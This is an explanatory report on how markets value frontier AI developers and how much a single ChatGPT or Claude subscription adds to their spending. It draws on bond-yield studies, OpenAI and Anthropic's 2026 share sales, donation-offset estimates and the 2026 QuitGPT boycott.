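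### Bond prices around new models

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so it may be more useful to look at how rates change when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They compared the changes in yields (the yearly returns buyers earn) with the changes around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

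Bond yields fell around the model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of that size raises the price of a 20-year bond that pays everything at the end by about 2%. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, possibly because some outside experts had already tried the models.

Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Around 17 releases, forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer, and around the other 13 they moved it further away. The table shows how often random dates would produce a change in yields as large as the real one, after allowing for the number of bonds in the study:

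| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 that brought forecasts closer | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 97.6% | 74.4% |

Yields therefore fell mainly when a model suggested that AI was progressing faster than expected. Another test, which allows for laboratories timing their releases in response to each other, gave weaker results, at 3% and 12% for the 17 releases. The pattern held when Andrews and Farboodi removed any single release, but removing certain sets of two or three could make it statistically insignificant. An earlier version of their paper, covering only releases from 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell, so the result doesn't depend on the releases they added later.

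The direction is the opposite of what the simple interest-rate test predicts. If investors had become more confident of explosive growth or more afraid of extinction, yields should have risen. In the simplest model, each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over all 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which Andrews and Farboodi themselves consider surprisingly large. They discuss several other explanations:

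- **Workers' fears.** Good news about AI might make shareholders richer while other people worry about their wages, save more and buy bonds. Caleb Maresca has built a model in which AI lowers interest rates this way even though the whole economy grows faster.
- **Savings of the rich.** Wealthy people save a larger part of any extra money. If AI makes wealthy shareholders richer, some of their gains may go into bonds, as in a model by Ricardo Caballero.
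- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth would bring in more tax and make the US government likelier to repay its debts, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

Under the first two explanations, investors could expect a great deal from AI and still accept lower interest rates. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that bond investors think AI could affect the whole economy, but it can't show that they expect superintelligence, because an investor who expected AI only to replace many office jobs might buy the same bonds.

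Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, showed no consistent response to the releases. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies trying to build superintelligence, so if investors paid mainly for progress towards it, one would expect Nvidia's shares to respond. However, Nvidia's share price moves so much from day to day that a modest response would be hard to detect.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, found that yields fell around the release of new closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download and run. This would fit the explanation about wealthy savers if investors expect closed models to enrich a few owners and open ones to spread the gains more widely.

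Corporate spending suggests greater optimism about growth than bond yields do. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital goods in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend about twice as much in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Their model implies that the companies expect fast economic growth but are very uncertain about it. The spending is evidence of what the people who run the companies believe. Founders with controlling votes, like Mark Zuckerberg, can spend this much without other investors' agreement.

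### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic offer a more direct comparison because they are similar businesses and both were selling shares in November 2026. Their finances were very different:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Third-quarter revenue, as a yearly rate | $40 billion | $68 billion |
| Valuation divided by that revenue | 31 | 22 |
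| Third-quarter operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Money raised in the autumn | $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted | $118 billion |

OpenAI had already cut its price from at least $1.4 trillion. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that not one wealthy client had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors, Faisal reports. Investors worried most about the valuation, then about OpenAI's ability to raise cash, according to The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026).

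These concerns suggest that revenue and losses mattered to the investors OpenAI still needed. Someone who bought shares mainly for a chance at superintelligence would care less about one quarter's loss, especially if most of it paid for research. OpenAI's technology was still improving, but that wasn't enough to fill the round. The day before investors wired the $11 billion, the company released a cybersecurity model that its engineers had used to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Deutscher.

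OpenAI was also asking a higher price per dollar of revenue than Anthropic. At Anthropic's multiple of 22 times revenue, OpenAI would be worth about $880 billion, only slightly more than its March valuation. Adjusting for the fees that Anthropic includes in its revenue would raise this to about $960 billion, still well below the $1.25 trillion OpenAI was asking. Dina reports that one investor in both companies told the Financial Times that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". OpenAI's asking price was 17% below Anthropic's listing price, and only 11% below the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic was trading by early December.

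Growth probably matters as much as the level of revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Oreskovic. OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of September was 77% higher than a year earlier, according to Deutscher. That is fast for a company of its size but far slower than Anthropic's growth. In October, AI shares fell sharply on a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than investors had believed. Nvidia's shares, by contrast, have shown no clear response to new models, though the October fall is only one event.

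Several other things could explain why Anthropic found it easier to raise money:

**Anthropic's shares are easier to sell.** People who bought them at the listing could sell the next day, whereas buyers of OpenAI's private shares may have to wait until the company lists in 2027. Many investors would want a lower price in exchange for waiting.

**Anthropic may have drawn some investment away from OpenAI.** Large funds limit how much they put into one industry. A fund saving cash for the biggest share offering in history had less to invest in OpenAI.

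**Investors were nervous about AI in general.** On Anthropic's second day of trading, its shares fell 8.5%, Nvidia's about 14% and AMD's about 13% (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic’s $83 IPO*). Nvidia also faced a reported accounting investigation, and the sell-off had begun before Anthropic listed. This nervousness helps explain why Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion investors first expected. It is a poor explanation for the gap between the two companies, because Anthropic raised its money in the same market.

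**OpenAI couldn't easily lower its price.** In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) describes the company as caught in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower price than in the previous sale. Some investors had already paid $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and they would have taken an immediate paper loss if the next buyers had paid a lower price. Two investors nevertheless told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless enthusiasm for AI recovers quickly.

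**Investors may think Anthropic is more likely to build superintelligence.** A developer that covers its own costs can keep doing research even if investors lose patience. So someone who expects one winner to take most of the gains might choose Anthropic for its revenue, but care about that revenue only as a way to reach superintelligence.

This last possibility is hard to rule out. But investors' complaints to journalists were about price and cash, and the simplest reading is that they judged OpenAI as they would judge other fast-growing companies with large losses. Still, to pay 20 to 30 times revenue, investors must expect either exceptional growth without superintelligence or some chance of superintelligence, and the comparison can't show how much each expectation contributes to the price.

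### Who sets the price

A company's share price depends heavily on how much money it needs. Suppose believers in superintelligence have $5 billion to invest in a developer and would invest at a valuation of $2 trillion. Other investors have $50 billion, but they look mainly at revenue and won't accept a valuation above $1 trillion. If the developer needs $2 billion, it can sell only to the believers and get the higher price. If it needs $20 billion, it has to attract the other investors too, and its valuation falls to $1 trillion. Economists call the last investor the company has to attract the "marginal investor".

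Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no revenue, so a revenue multiple can't explain its price. The company raised only $2 billion in that round. A small group of investors who expect superintelligence could have supplied that much, perhaps together with others who hoped a larger company would buy it. Sceptics had no practical way to bet against it because its shares don't trade on a stock market. The most enthusiastic investors probably set the price of companies like this, so the valuations are weak evidence of what anyone else believes.

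OpenAI spends too much to raise all its money from enthusiasts such as SoftBank. Its cash burn for 2026 is more than 20 times what Safe Superintelligence raised in that round. OpenAI also needs money from funds that compare it with Anthropic and ask when it will stop losing money. In the autumn, those funds seem to have been the marginal investors, and many of them refused to pay the price.

Large funds and the public now set Anthropic's share price every trading day, and sceptics can bet against the shares. The marginal buyer probably expects several more years of very fast revenue growth. In PitchBook's optimistic case, such growth could justify a $1.5 trillion valuation without superintelligence. Believers in superintelligence may own many of the shares, but Anthropic can raise money even if the marginal buyer doesn't share their belief.

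## Whether one customer's payment or use funds the company

A $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription leaves OpenAI with roughly $100 a year after the cost of delivering the product. The added revenue may also help the company raise perhaps another $30 to $140 from investors. Whether OpenAI then spends more on AI depends on how easily it could have raised the same money without the subscriber. Anthropic now has so much cash that one subscription probably makes almost no difference to its plans. A free user seems to add or cost OpenAI only a few dollars a year.

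### What is left of $240

OpenAI kept 42.6% of its revenue after delivery costs in 2025. At that margin, a year's subscription at $20 a month leaves:

$240 × 42.6% ≈ $102

The other $138 pays for delivering the service, mostly running models. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so Microsoft would get around $112 of the $240. Some of that is profit for Microsoft, which builds data centres, so money that OpenAI can't spend on research may still help to expand AI.

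The $102 is probably too low for a typical subscriber, because OpenAI's delivery costs seem to include much of the cost of free use. If free users accounted for a third of those costs, serving paying customers cost $5 billion in 2025 and the subscription leaves $148. If free users accounted for two-thirds, it leaves $194.

Heavy users leave the company with much less money, because they pay a flat price however much they use. One software developer worked out that the output from an Anthropic subscription would have cost $2,422 at the company's usual prices per unit of text. The developer would have bought only a third or a quarter as much at those prices, so Anthropic lost less than $2,422 in sales. But a customer like this can easily cost a company more than the subscription brings in.

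Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, as Kahn reports, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, $240 from a Claude subscriber would leave about $205 after the cost of serving them. The true amount left may well be lower, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each use.

### How revenue brings in investors' money

Investors often value a company at a multiple of its revenue, so extra revenue can raise the price of its shares. At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI's valuation is about 35.7 times its expected 2026 revenue of $35 billion. If investors pay as much for one more dollar of revenue as for the average dollar, $240 adds about $8,571 to the valuation. OpenAI wants to sell 1.6% of the company for $20 billion, and the same 1.6% would now bring in slightly more:

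$240 × ($1.25 trillion ÷ $35 billion) × 1.6% ≈ $137

In the round that ended in March 2026, OpenAI sold 14.3% of itself at a valuation of $852 billion. The same calculation for a similar round gives about $840.

The valuation affects the estimate only through the money raised, which equals the valuation multiplied by the share sold. The estimate is therefore $240 times the money raised, divided by revenue. The March figure is about six times as high because OpenAI raised about six times as much.

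| OpenAI share sale | Raised, $ billion | Yearly revenue, $ billion | Extra money from a $240 subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2026, secured by early December | 11 | 35 | $75 |
| Autumn 2026, full target | 20 | 35 | $137 |
| March 2026 | 122 | 35 | about $840 |
| March 2026, using 2025 revenue | 122 | 13 | about $2,240 |

The last two rows differ only in which year's revenue the investors had in mind. Another reason both are too high is that Amazon and Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the March money and wanted OpenAI as a customer. Someone who subscribes now can't affect that round. The $840 is an estimate of what a subscription could add to a future round of the same size. If such rounds came only every two years, it would take two years of payments to add that much.

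All these figures depend on OpenAI selling a fixed share of itself and spending whatever the sale raises. They also depend on investors expecting the subscriber to stay. If investors expected the subscriber to leave next year, they would pay much less for the $240.

A $240 subscription can raise OpenAI's valuation on average, even though no investor will notice it. Suppose investors see OpenAI's revenue only to the nearest $100 million. One subscription has a chance of about 1 in 417,000 of pushing the figure up a step, which would add about $3.6 billion to the valuation. So although the subscription will almost certainly change nothing, its average effect on the valuation is still $8,571.

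### If investors pay for superintelligence

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that one more dollar of revenue earns the average multiple. Part of OpenAI's price may come from the hope of superintelligence, and $240 from a chatbot user does little to change that hope. In the earlier example of an invented AI company, superintelligence accounted for 62.5% of the price, which leaves 37.5% for the ordinary business. The table shows how the estimates shrink:

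| Part of the price that depends on revenue | Autumn target | Round like March's |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $137 | $840 |
| 37.5% | $51 | $310 |
| 10% | $14 | $84 |
| None | $0 | $0 |

The last row is too extreme, because even investors who care only about superintelligence want the company to survive long enough to build it, and revenue helps it survive.

An extra dollar of revenue could also be worth more than the average one. Investors pay for growth, and more revenue this year means faster growth this year. If 1% more revenue made OpenAI worth 2% more, the $137 would double to $274.

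Events in the autumn allow a very rough check. Landymore reported a cut of nearly $20 billion in annualized revenue, and OpenAI's asking price fell by about $150 billion. If the cut caused the whole fall, investors took off roughly $7.50 for each dollar of revenue cut, much less than the average multiple. At that rate, a subscription would add about $29 to the autumn round instead of $137.

However, these were asking prices, and OpenAI may have already told some investors about the lower revenue when it asked for $1.4 trillion. AI shares were also falling, which could explain part of the drop. But OpenAI couldn't fill the round even at $1.25 trillion, so the price investors were willing to pay may have fallen further.

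### Could OpenAI simply sell more shares?

Many people who see no harm in subscribing argue that OpenAI isn't short of money. If a subscriber cancels, they say, OpenAI can sell another $102 of shares, which is less than a ten-billionth of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Its training plans stay the same, so the subscription only made OpenAI's owners slightly richer.

The same argument applies to the $137. If OpenAI has decided to raise $20 billion, a higher share price only reduces the dilution.

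The disagreement is about which decision OpenAI makes first. If it decides what to spend and then sells as many shares as it needs, a subscription adds nothing to its spending. If it decides what fraction of the company to sell and then spends what it gets, the subscription adds $102 directly and $137 through investors. The total of $239 is, by coincidence, almost exactly what the subscriber paid.

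Most companies are probably somewhere in between, because selling shares reduces the existing owners' stake. Research worth funding with customers' money may not be worth giving up part of the company for, especially if investors ask for better terms each time the company raises money.

Suppose investors demand a return 2 percentage points higher for every extra $10 billion they supply, and each extra $10 billion of research earns 3 points less than the last, because OpenAI does the most promising work first. OpenAI then raises money until the next dollar of research earns only the return investors demand.

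If customers then paid OpenAI an extra $10 billion, in this example it would spend $4 billion more on research, or 40 cents of each extra dollar, and raise $6 billion less from investors. The return investors demand and the return on the extra research would both fall by 1.2 points, so the two would match again.

The 40 cents would fall to zero if investors would supply any amount on the same terms, and rise to a full dollar if they would supply no more on any terms. A company that struggles to raise money is close to the second case. Losing a subscriber can cut its spending by more than the $102, because weaker revenue may also deter its remaining investors.

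### OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026

In April 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets for revenue and new users, and that some executives, including its finance chief, Sarah Friar, were worried that it couldn't pay for its data centre plans if revenue grew too slowly. Three days later, Friar said that a lack of compute was holding OpenAI back more than any lack of demand, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Says Company Hits Core Targets Despite Stretch Goals*. Both could be true, because a company can be short of chips this year and short of money for the data centres it wants in three years.

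The autumn share sale is stronger evidence that OpenAI is funding-constrained. In October, people close to the deal called it an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing and expected up to $30 billion from investors in the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). Faisal reports that the round was still open five weeks later. A company that didn't much need the money would have had little reason to keep it open.

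Still, OpenAI has the commitments from March and could try a lower price. It seems to be short of money on the terms it wants, which puts it well between the two extremes. Adding the $102 to the $29 from the rough check gives $131. If OpenAI spends between 40% and all of that, a year's subscription adds about $50 to $130 to its spending. Nobody has measured this, and a lower number is more plausible if investors will soon return to OpenAI.

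Anthropic, with roughly $250 billion on hand after its listing, is close to the other extreme. Its shares sold at $83, above the initial range of $70 to $78 reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). The $5 above the top of that range brought Anthropic about $7 billion, as much as 29 million people would pay in a year at $20 a month.

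Gaining or losing one subscriber therefore makes no practical difference to what Anthropic can afford today. Over several years, its customers as a whole matter a great deal. Discussing its compute commitments in its prospectus, the company wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Strong sales now may also lead it to order more compute for 2029.

It's unclear how closely Anthropic's spending follows its sales. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the prospectus, Parekh (2026) reports that the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly 15 times its level a year earlier, while its compute costs were only four times as high. In early 2025, Anthropic was spending $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue. Investors were paying for that compute long before customers could, which suggests that current revenue hasn't been the main limit on Anthropic's plans.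 But the company may also have wanted more compute in 2026 than it could get.

### When chips are scarce

These estimates assume that a company can always buy the computing power to serve one more customer. A company that is short of chips may not be able to. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said Anthropic could limit use, make new customers wait, or buy compute that is scarcer and may cost more. Anthropic could also use chips now assigned to research.

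The choice affects what a company loses when a subscriber leaves. This table uses OpenAI's average delivery cost of $138 and assumes that scarce compute costs 50% more than usual:

| How the company makes room for a subscriber | What it loses if the subscriber leaves |
|---|---|
| Sets stricter limits for other subscribers | $240, since its chips stay just as busy |
| Keeps a similar customer waiting | Nothing, since that customer takes the place |
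| Buys scarce compute for $207 | $33 |
| Takes chips from research | $240, but research gets back $138 of computing |

In the last case, subscribing slightly slows research this year, even though the money may speed it up later. Some early ChatGPT users made a similar argument in favour of paying. They hoped that heavy everyday demand would force OpenAI to raise prices, so that outside researchers who needed a lot of access would do less work on more capable AI.

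This can't last, because revenue helps a company order more chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. OpenAI's compute grew about 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, and Friar has said that its revenue grew in proportion, according to Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending*. Friar meant that more compute brings in more revenue, but the numbers would look the same if more revenue paid for more compute, so they can't show which caused the other.

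### Using the free version

The average free ChatGPT user appears to cost OpenAI slightly more than they directly bring in. If between a third and two-thirds of OpenAI's 2025 delivery costs came from free use, the average free user costs $2.80 to $5.60 a year. Advertising brings in about $2.20 per free user, so OpenAI loses between $0.60 and $3.40 a year on each one, on average.

Some free users subscribe later, though. If the average free user has a 2% chance of paying for a year, that chance is worth about $2 to OpenAI.

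Investors also look at user numbers. If a tenth of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation comes from its roughly 900 million free users, each accounts for $139 of it. Selling 1.6% of the company would then raise about $2.20 per free user. Adding the full $2 may overstate the benefit, since investors value free users partly because some will subscribe. With all three effects, the average free user leaves OpenAI about $1 to $4 better off. These assumptions could easily be wrong by enough to turn that into a small loss, but not by enough to make a free user as valuable as a subscriber.

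Users also supply data. OpenAI can use conversations from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off. In 2024, one person who urged others to cancel ChatGPT also told them not to use the free version, because their data might be worth more to OpenAI than their subscription.

Most people's data is very unlikely to be worth $240 a year to OpenAI. If data from a billion users were worth $10 billion a year, more than half of the company's 2025 research budget, the average would be $10 per user. An average of $240 would require a total of $240 billion. An expert who corrects the model's mistakes in a rare subject may supply data worth much more than $10, but a million similar requests for a recipe probably improve it little.

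A person who wants to support OpenAI as little as possible would therefore do better to stop using ChatGPT than to run up the company's costs. Switching from the paid version to the free one already removes most of a customer's support.

### How much would offset a subscription?

Some people who think advanced AI is dangerous pay for chatbots anyway and donate to AI safety organisations to make up for it. In 2025, a member of an online forum built a simple model to estimate how much they should give. The model's average estimate was $0.87 for each dollar spent on a subscription, or about $17 a month for someone who pays $20.

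The model estimates how much a dollar of revenue adds to what AI companies can raise and spend. It divides that amount by the total spending of all frontier companies to get the subscriber's share of the harm, then multiplies that share by what it would cost to prevent all the harm.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Added valuation per dollar of revenue | About $7, though the forum member saw arguments for anything from almost nothing to $36 |
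| Money raised, as a share of valuation | 5% to 20% |
| Frontier companies' spending in 2026 | $66 billion |
| Yearly spending on AI safety at the time | $30 million to $100 million |
| Spending needed to offset the harm | 10 to 100 times as much |

With a valuation gain of $7, 10% of it raised, and $5 billion to offset all the harm, a dollar of subscription calls for a donation of about 5 cents:

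$1 × 7 × 10% × ($5 billion ÷ $66 billion) ≈ $0.05

That is close to the model's median of $0.06, or $1.20 a month on a $20 subscription. The average is more than 14 times as high because a few unfavourable combinations produce very large answers. Even setting all the uncertain inputs in the table to their highest values gives only $1.09.

If the results follow a log-normal distribution, which is common when several uncertain numbers are multiplied together, 90% of them fall between about $0.001 and $2.70. Only about one in eight is higher than the average of $0.87. Someone who wants to be fairly sure of covering their own share of the harm might therefore give several dollars for each dollar they spend, while someone who uses the median would give almost nothing.

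The least certain input is the cost of preventing the harm. Nobody knows whether 10 times the present spending on safety would be enough, or whether any amount would. The forum member admitted having no idea what the true figure is, and said it is clearly false that money alone could make AI safe. If a safety group can't find good people to hire, an extra donation also does less than the average one.

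The model's spending figure of $66 billion a year is also too low. The model assumes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had raised $63 billion, that this was half of the industry's total, and that the money would last 18 months, which works out to $84 billion a year. Actual spending is higher still. OpenAI expects to spend about $80 billion in cash in 2026, and Anthropic had operating costs of about $34.5 billion in the first nine months. Using only the sum of those two amounts would cut the recommended donation by more than 40%, unless the cost of preventing the harm grows with spending.

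The model also leaves out the $102 that a subscriber provides directly. With a valuation of 7 times revenue and 10% of that valuation raised, each dollar of revenue adds 70 cents to spending in the model. Including OpenAI's margin of 43 cents per dollar would raise the donation by about 60%, so this omission roughly cancels out the low spending figure.

After all this, the forum member decided to donate a dollar for every dollar spent on Claude, partly because it was a round number.

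### Cancelling, offsetting or not worrying

People who worry about AI have argued over whether to pay for subscriptions since OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Plus for $20 a month in 2023. *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, a forum post written soon after GPT-4's release, argued for subscribing and donating to offset the payment. Its writer expected to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years and planned to give $240 each to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, and GovAI, which studies how to regulate it.

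The writer thought OpenAI was reckless, but also that people who worry about AI would put themselves at a disadvantage by refusing to use it. A public donation shows others that the donor takes the problem seriously, and may encourage them to do the same. The writer's only reason for matching the subscription dollar for dollar was that it is an easy amount for people to agree on.

A common objection is that donors should give wherever their money does the most good. If malaria charities save more lives per dollar than AI safety groups, paying for ChatGPT doesn't change that. Someone who accepts this could still give more in total because of the subscription, but wouldn't have to give the extra money to AI safety.

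One reader questioned whether paying OpenAI was harmful at all, arguing that venture investors tend to want fast results, so steady income from customers might make the company less reckless. OpenAI's later history offers little support for this argument, because its revenue and its need for investors' money have both grown enormously.

The argument for cancelling OpenAI subscriptions gained support in May 2024, when the company dissolved its team for keeping superintelligence under control. One former subscriber had trusted OpenAI's safety researchers to know whether the company was behaving well, and cancelled when several of them left. Another argued that even a tiny contribution matters if the possible harm is large enough.

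A rough calculation shows why some people find that persuasive. Suppose OpenAI's spending in 2026 raises the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and every dollar contributes equally. If a subscription adds $239 to about $80 billion of spending, it raises the chance of extinction by about 1 in 335 billion. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of about one-fortieth of a life, which many people would consider a lot of harm for a year of ChatGPT.

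The answer depends almost entirely on the invented figure of 0.1 points. If a competitor would do the same research a few months later, most of the risk would exist without OpenAI. Someone who thinks OpenAI's work makes people safer would count the same subscription as a small benefit.

**People who saw no reason to worry** mostly argued that OpenAI had plenty of money and that one payment was too small to matter. The first point was much stronger in 2023 than it is now. On the second, OpenAI does spend $240 about every tenth of a second, but a small action isn't necessarily harmless if many people take it. Others pointed out that a chatbot could make them more productive, and that someone who works on AI safety or donates to it might easily do more good with the extra time than the subscription does harm.

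What a person does after cancelling also matters. Several people who cancelled their OpenAI subscriptions switched to Claude because they trusted Anthropic more. Switching currently moves money from a developer that is short of it to one that has plenty, so it may slightly reduce the two companies' combined spending this year. It also helps Anthropic's sales grow, and its investors are paying for that growth.

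### Size and complicity

Some objections to paying don't depend on how much the payment increases the company's spending. A person may refuse to buy from a company because they don't want to take part in what it is doing, as some vegetarians would refuse meat even if they knew the farm would raise just as many animals. Showing that the person's $240 adds only $50 to OpenAI's spending, or nothing, doesn't answer this objection.

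A donation may not answer it either. One critic of offsets compared them to eating factory-farmed meat and then giving money to an animal charity. A large enough donation can make up for the harm, but if taking part is itself wrong, the donor has still done something wrong.

Refusing to pay can also have effects unrelated to OpenAI's revenue. In 2023, one forum member suggested that people who warn about AI might be more convincing if they didn't pay for it themselves, and that explaining the decision to a friend could start a useful conversation. Campaigners who want many people to cancel at once hope for a much larger effect than one customer could have alone.

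A large effect wouldn't settle the matter either. If a subscription added the full $840 to what OpenAI could raise, someone who believes that OpenAI will cure diseases would have more reason to subscribe. People can use the estimates to judge how much they add to a company's spending, but not whether that spending is good or bad.

A person who wants no part in funding OpenAI also has to decide how far to go in avoiding indirect payments. Another critic of cancelling pointed out that thousands of companies that make or sell everyday goods have AI subscriptions, which their customers help pay for. Avoiding all of those companies is nearly impossible, so most people who object to complicity avoid only paying AI companies directly.

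## What happened when many people cancelled ChatGPT

In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to cancel ChatGPT because of OpenAI's political ties. Its organisers counted more than 2.5 million participants by early March and later 4.5 million, but they estimated that they had directly caused only about 200,000 cancellations. Those would cost OpenAI roughly $48 million a year, or 0.14% of its expected 2026 revenue. The wider backlash probably helped change OpenAI's contract with the US military. It also led many people to switch to Claude, which kept their money within the frontier AI industry.

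### From donations to the Pentagon

The QuitGPT campaign began in January 2026, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Donald Trump. The organisers also objected that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations, was screening résumés with a tool that runs on an OpenAI model. They at first demanded that OpenAI's executives stop all donations to Trump, other Republicans and a technology industry fund that opposes state regulation of AI.

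The campaign grew much faster after 27 February. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that strike without human oversight. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal worth up to $200 million to put its models on classified military networks, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI said the Pentagon had accepted similar limits, but many critics didn't trust the wording.

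The organisers then also demanded that OpenAI bar anyone from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They told the non-profit Psst.org, in an interview titled *Raving Against the Machine*, that they weren't against AI and would end the boycott only once OpenAI had verifiably met their demands.

### What the campaign counted

| When, in 2026 | Participants | What the organisers counted |
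|---|---|---|
| February | 17,000 | Pledges on the website |
| Late February, before the Pentagon deal | 700,000 | People who joined on the website or shared the campaign |
| 2 March | 1.5 million | Cancellations, shared messages and sign-ups |
| First week of March | 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges and shared messages |
| June | 4 million | Signatures, share counts and app data |

The first figure comes from TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The March figures come from Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026) and FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. The June figure appeared in Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

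None of these totals is a count of cancelled subscriptions, and most could include people who shared a post but kept paying, or who had never paid. The introduction to the Psst.org interview nevertheless claims that more than four million people cancelled. The organisers themselves estimated 200,000 cancellations, which is less than one in twenty of their 4.5 million participants, and Psst.org hadn't verified that estimate.

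The organisers also claimed that these cancellations had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. That comes to $7,500 per cancellation, about 31 times a year's subscription, so they probably applied a revenue multiple to the lost fees. Nobody could have observed such a fall directly, because OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock market.

### Uninstalls, cancellations and returns

Independent data confirm a sudden reaction. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February from the previous day. One-star reviews rose 775%. The organisers' figure for the rise in uninstalls, almost 600%, is about twice as high.

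But most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and deleting the app doesn't by itself end a subscription. ChatGPT's US daily users fell 13% on that Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday. Lee puts the fall from the previous week at only 2%, so much of the drop may have been normal for a weekend. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% on the Monday.

Uninstalls stayed high for at least a month. They were 413% above the previous year's level in March and 132% above it in April, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). An app with more users also has more people who can delete it, and ChatGPT's monthly users had grown by a reported 168%, according to Feedbagel's *ChatGPT growth slows as uninstalls surge ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. That growth could account for much or all of the April increase, but not all of the March increase.

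The best evidence on paying customers comes from YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, which used emailed receipts to follow about 43,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80% were still paying. That figure would include anyone who cancelled in March and came back by June, and the firm may have missed some cancellations. The study also makes no comparison with an earlier six months, so the 20% who left can't all be attributed to the boycott.

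OpenAI had about 50 million paying consumers in February, according to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. If subscribers everywhere left at the rate in YipitData's panel, about 10 million would have gone by June, and the organisers' 200,000 would be 2% of that total.

### What the cancellations cost OpenAI

This table assumes that each person had paid $20 a month and stayed away for a year. The third column subtracts what OpenAI saves by no longer serving them, calculated from its average 2025 margin.

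| People who cancel | Lost revenue | Loss after savings | Share of $35 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (organisers' estimate) | $48 million | $20 million | 0.14% |
| 500,000 | $120 million | $51 million | 0.34% |
| 2.5 million (all participants in early March) | $600 million | $255 million | 1.7% |
| 4.5 million (all participants later) | $1.08 billion | $459 million | 3.1% |

In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, the newsletter writer Alberto described a scenario in which 10 million people quit ChatGPT, which Alberto thought was more than the true number. Alberto assumed that one in twenty of them had been paying, which gives 500,000 lost subscribers. A year's fees from that many subscribers would cover about one day of OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026.

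New customers soon outnumbered those who left. By the autumn, OpenAI reported more than 100 million paying users and over a billion weekly users, up from 900 million weekly users in February. The paying total may include some people left out of the February count of consumers, but the difference is so large that the number of paying users almost certainly grew. OpenAI might have grown faster without the boycott, but nobody knows by how much.

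### Where people went

Claude benefited most. According to Lee, it rose from 124th in Apple's US App Store on 28 January to first on 28 February. Its revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose 28% on the Friday and another 25% on the Saturday, or 60% in total. Alberto notes that Anthropic reported record sign-ups every day that week and said its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year.

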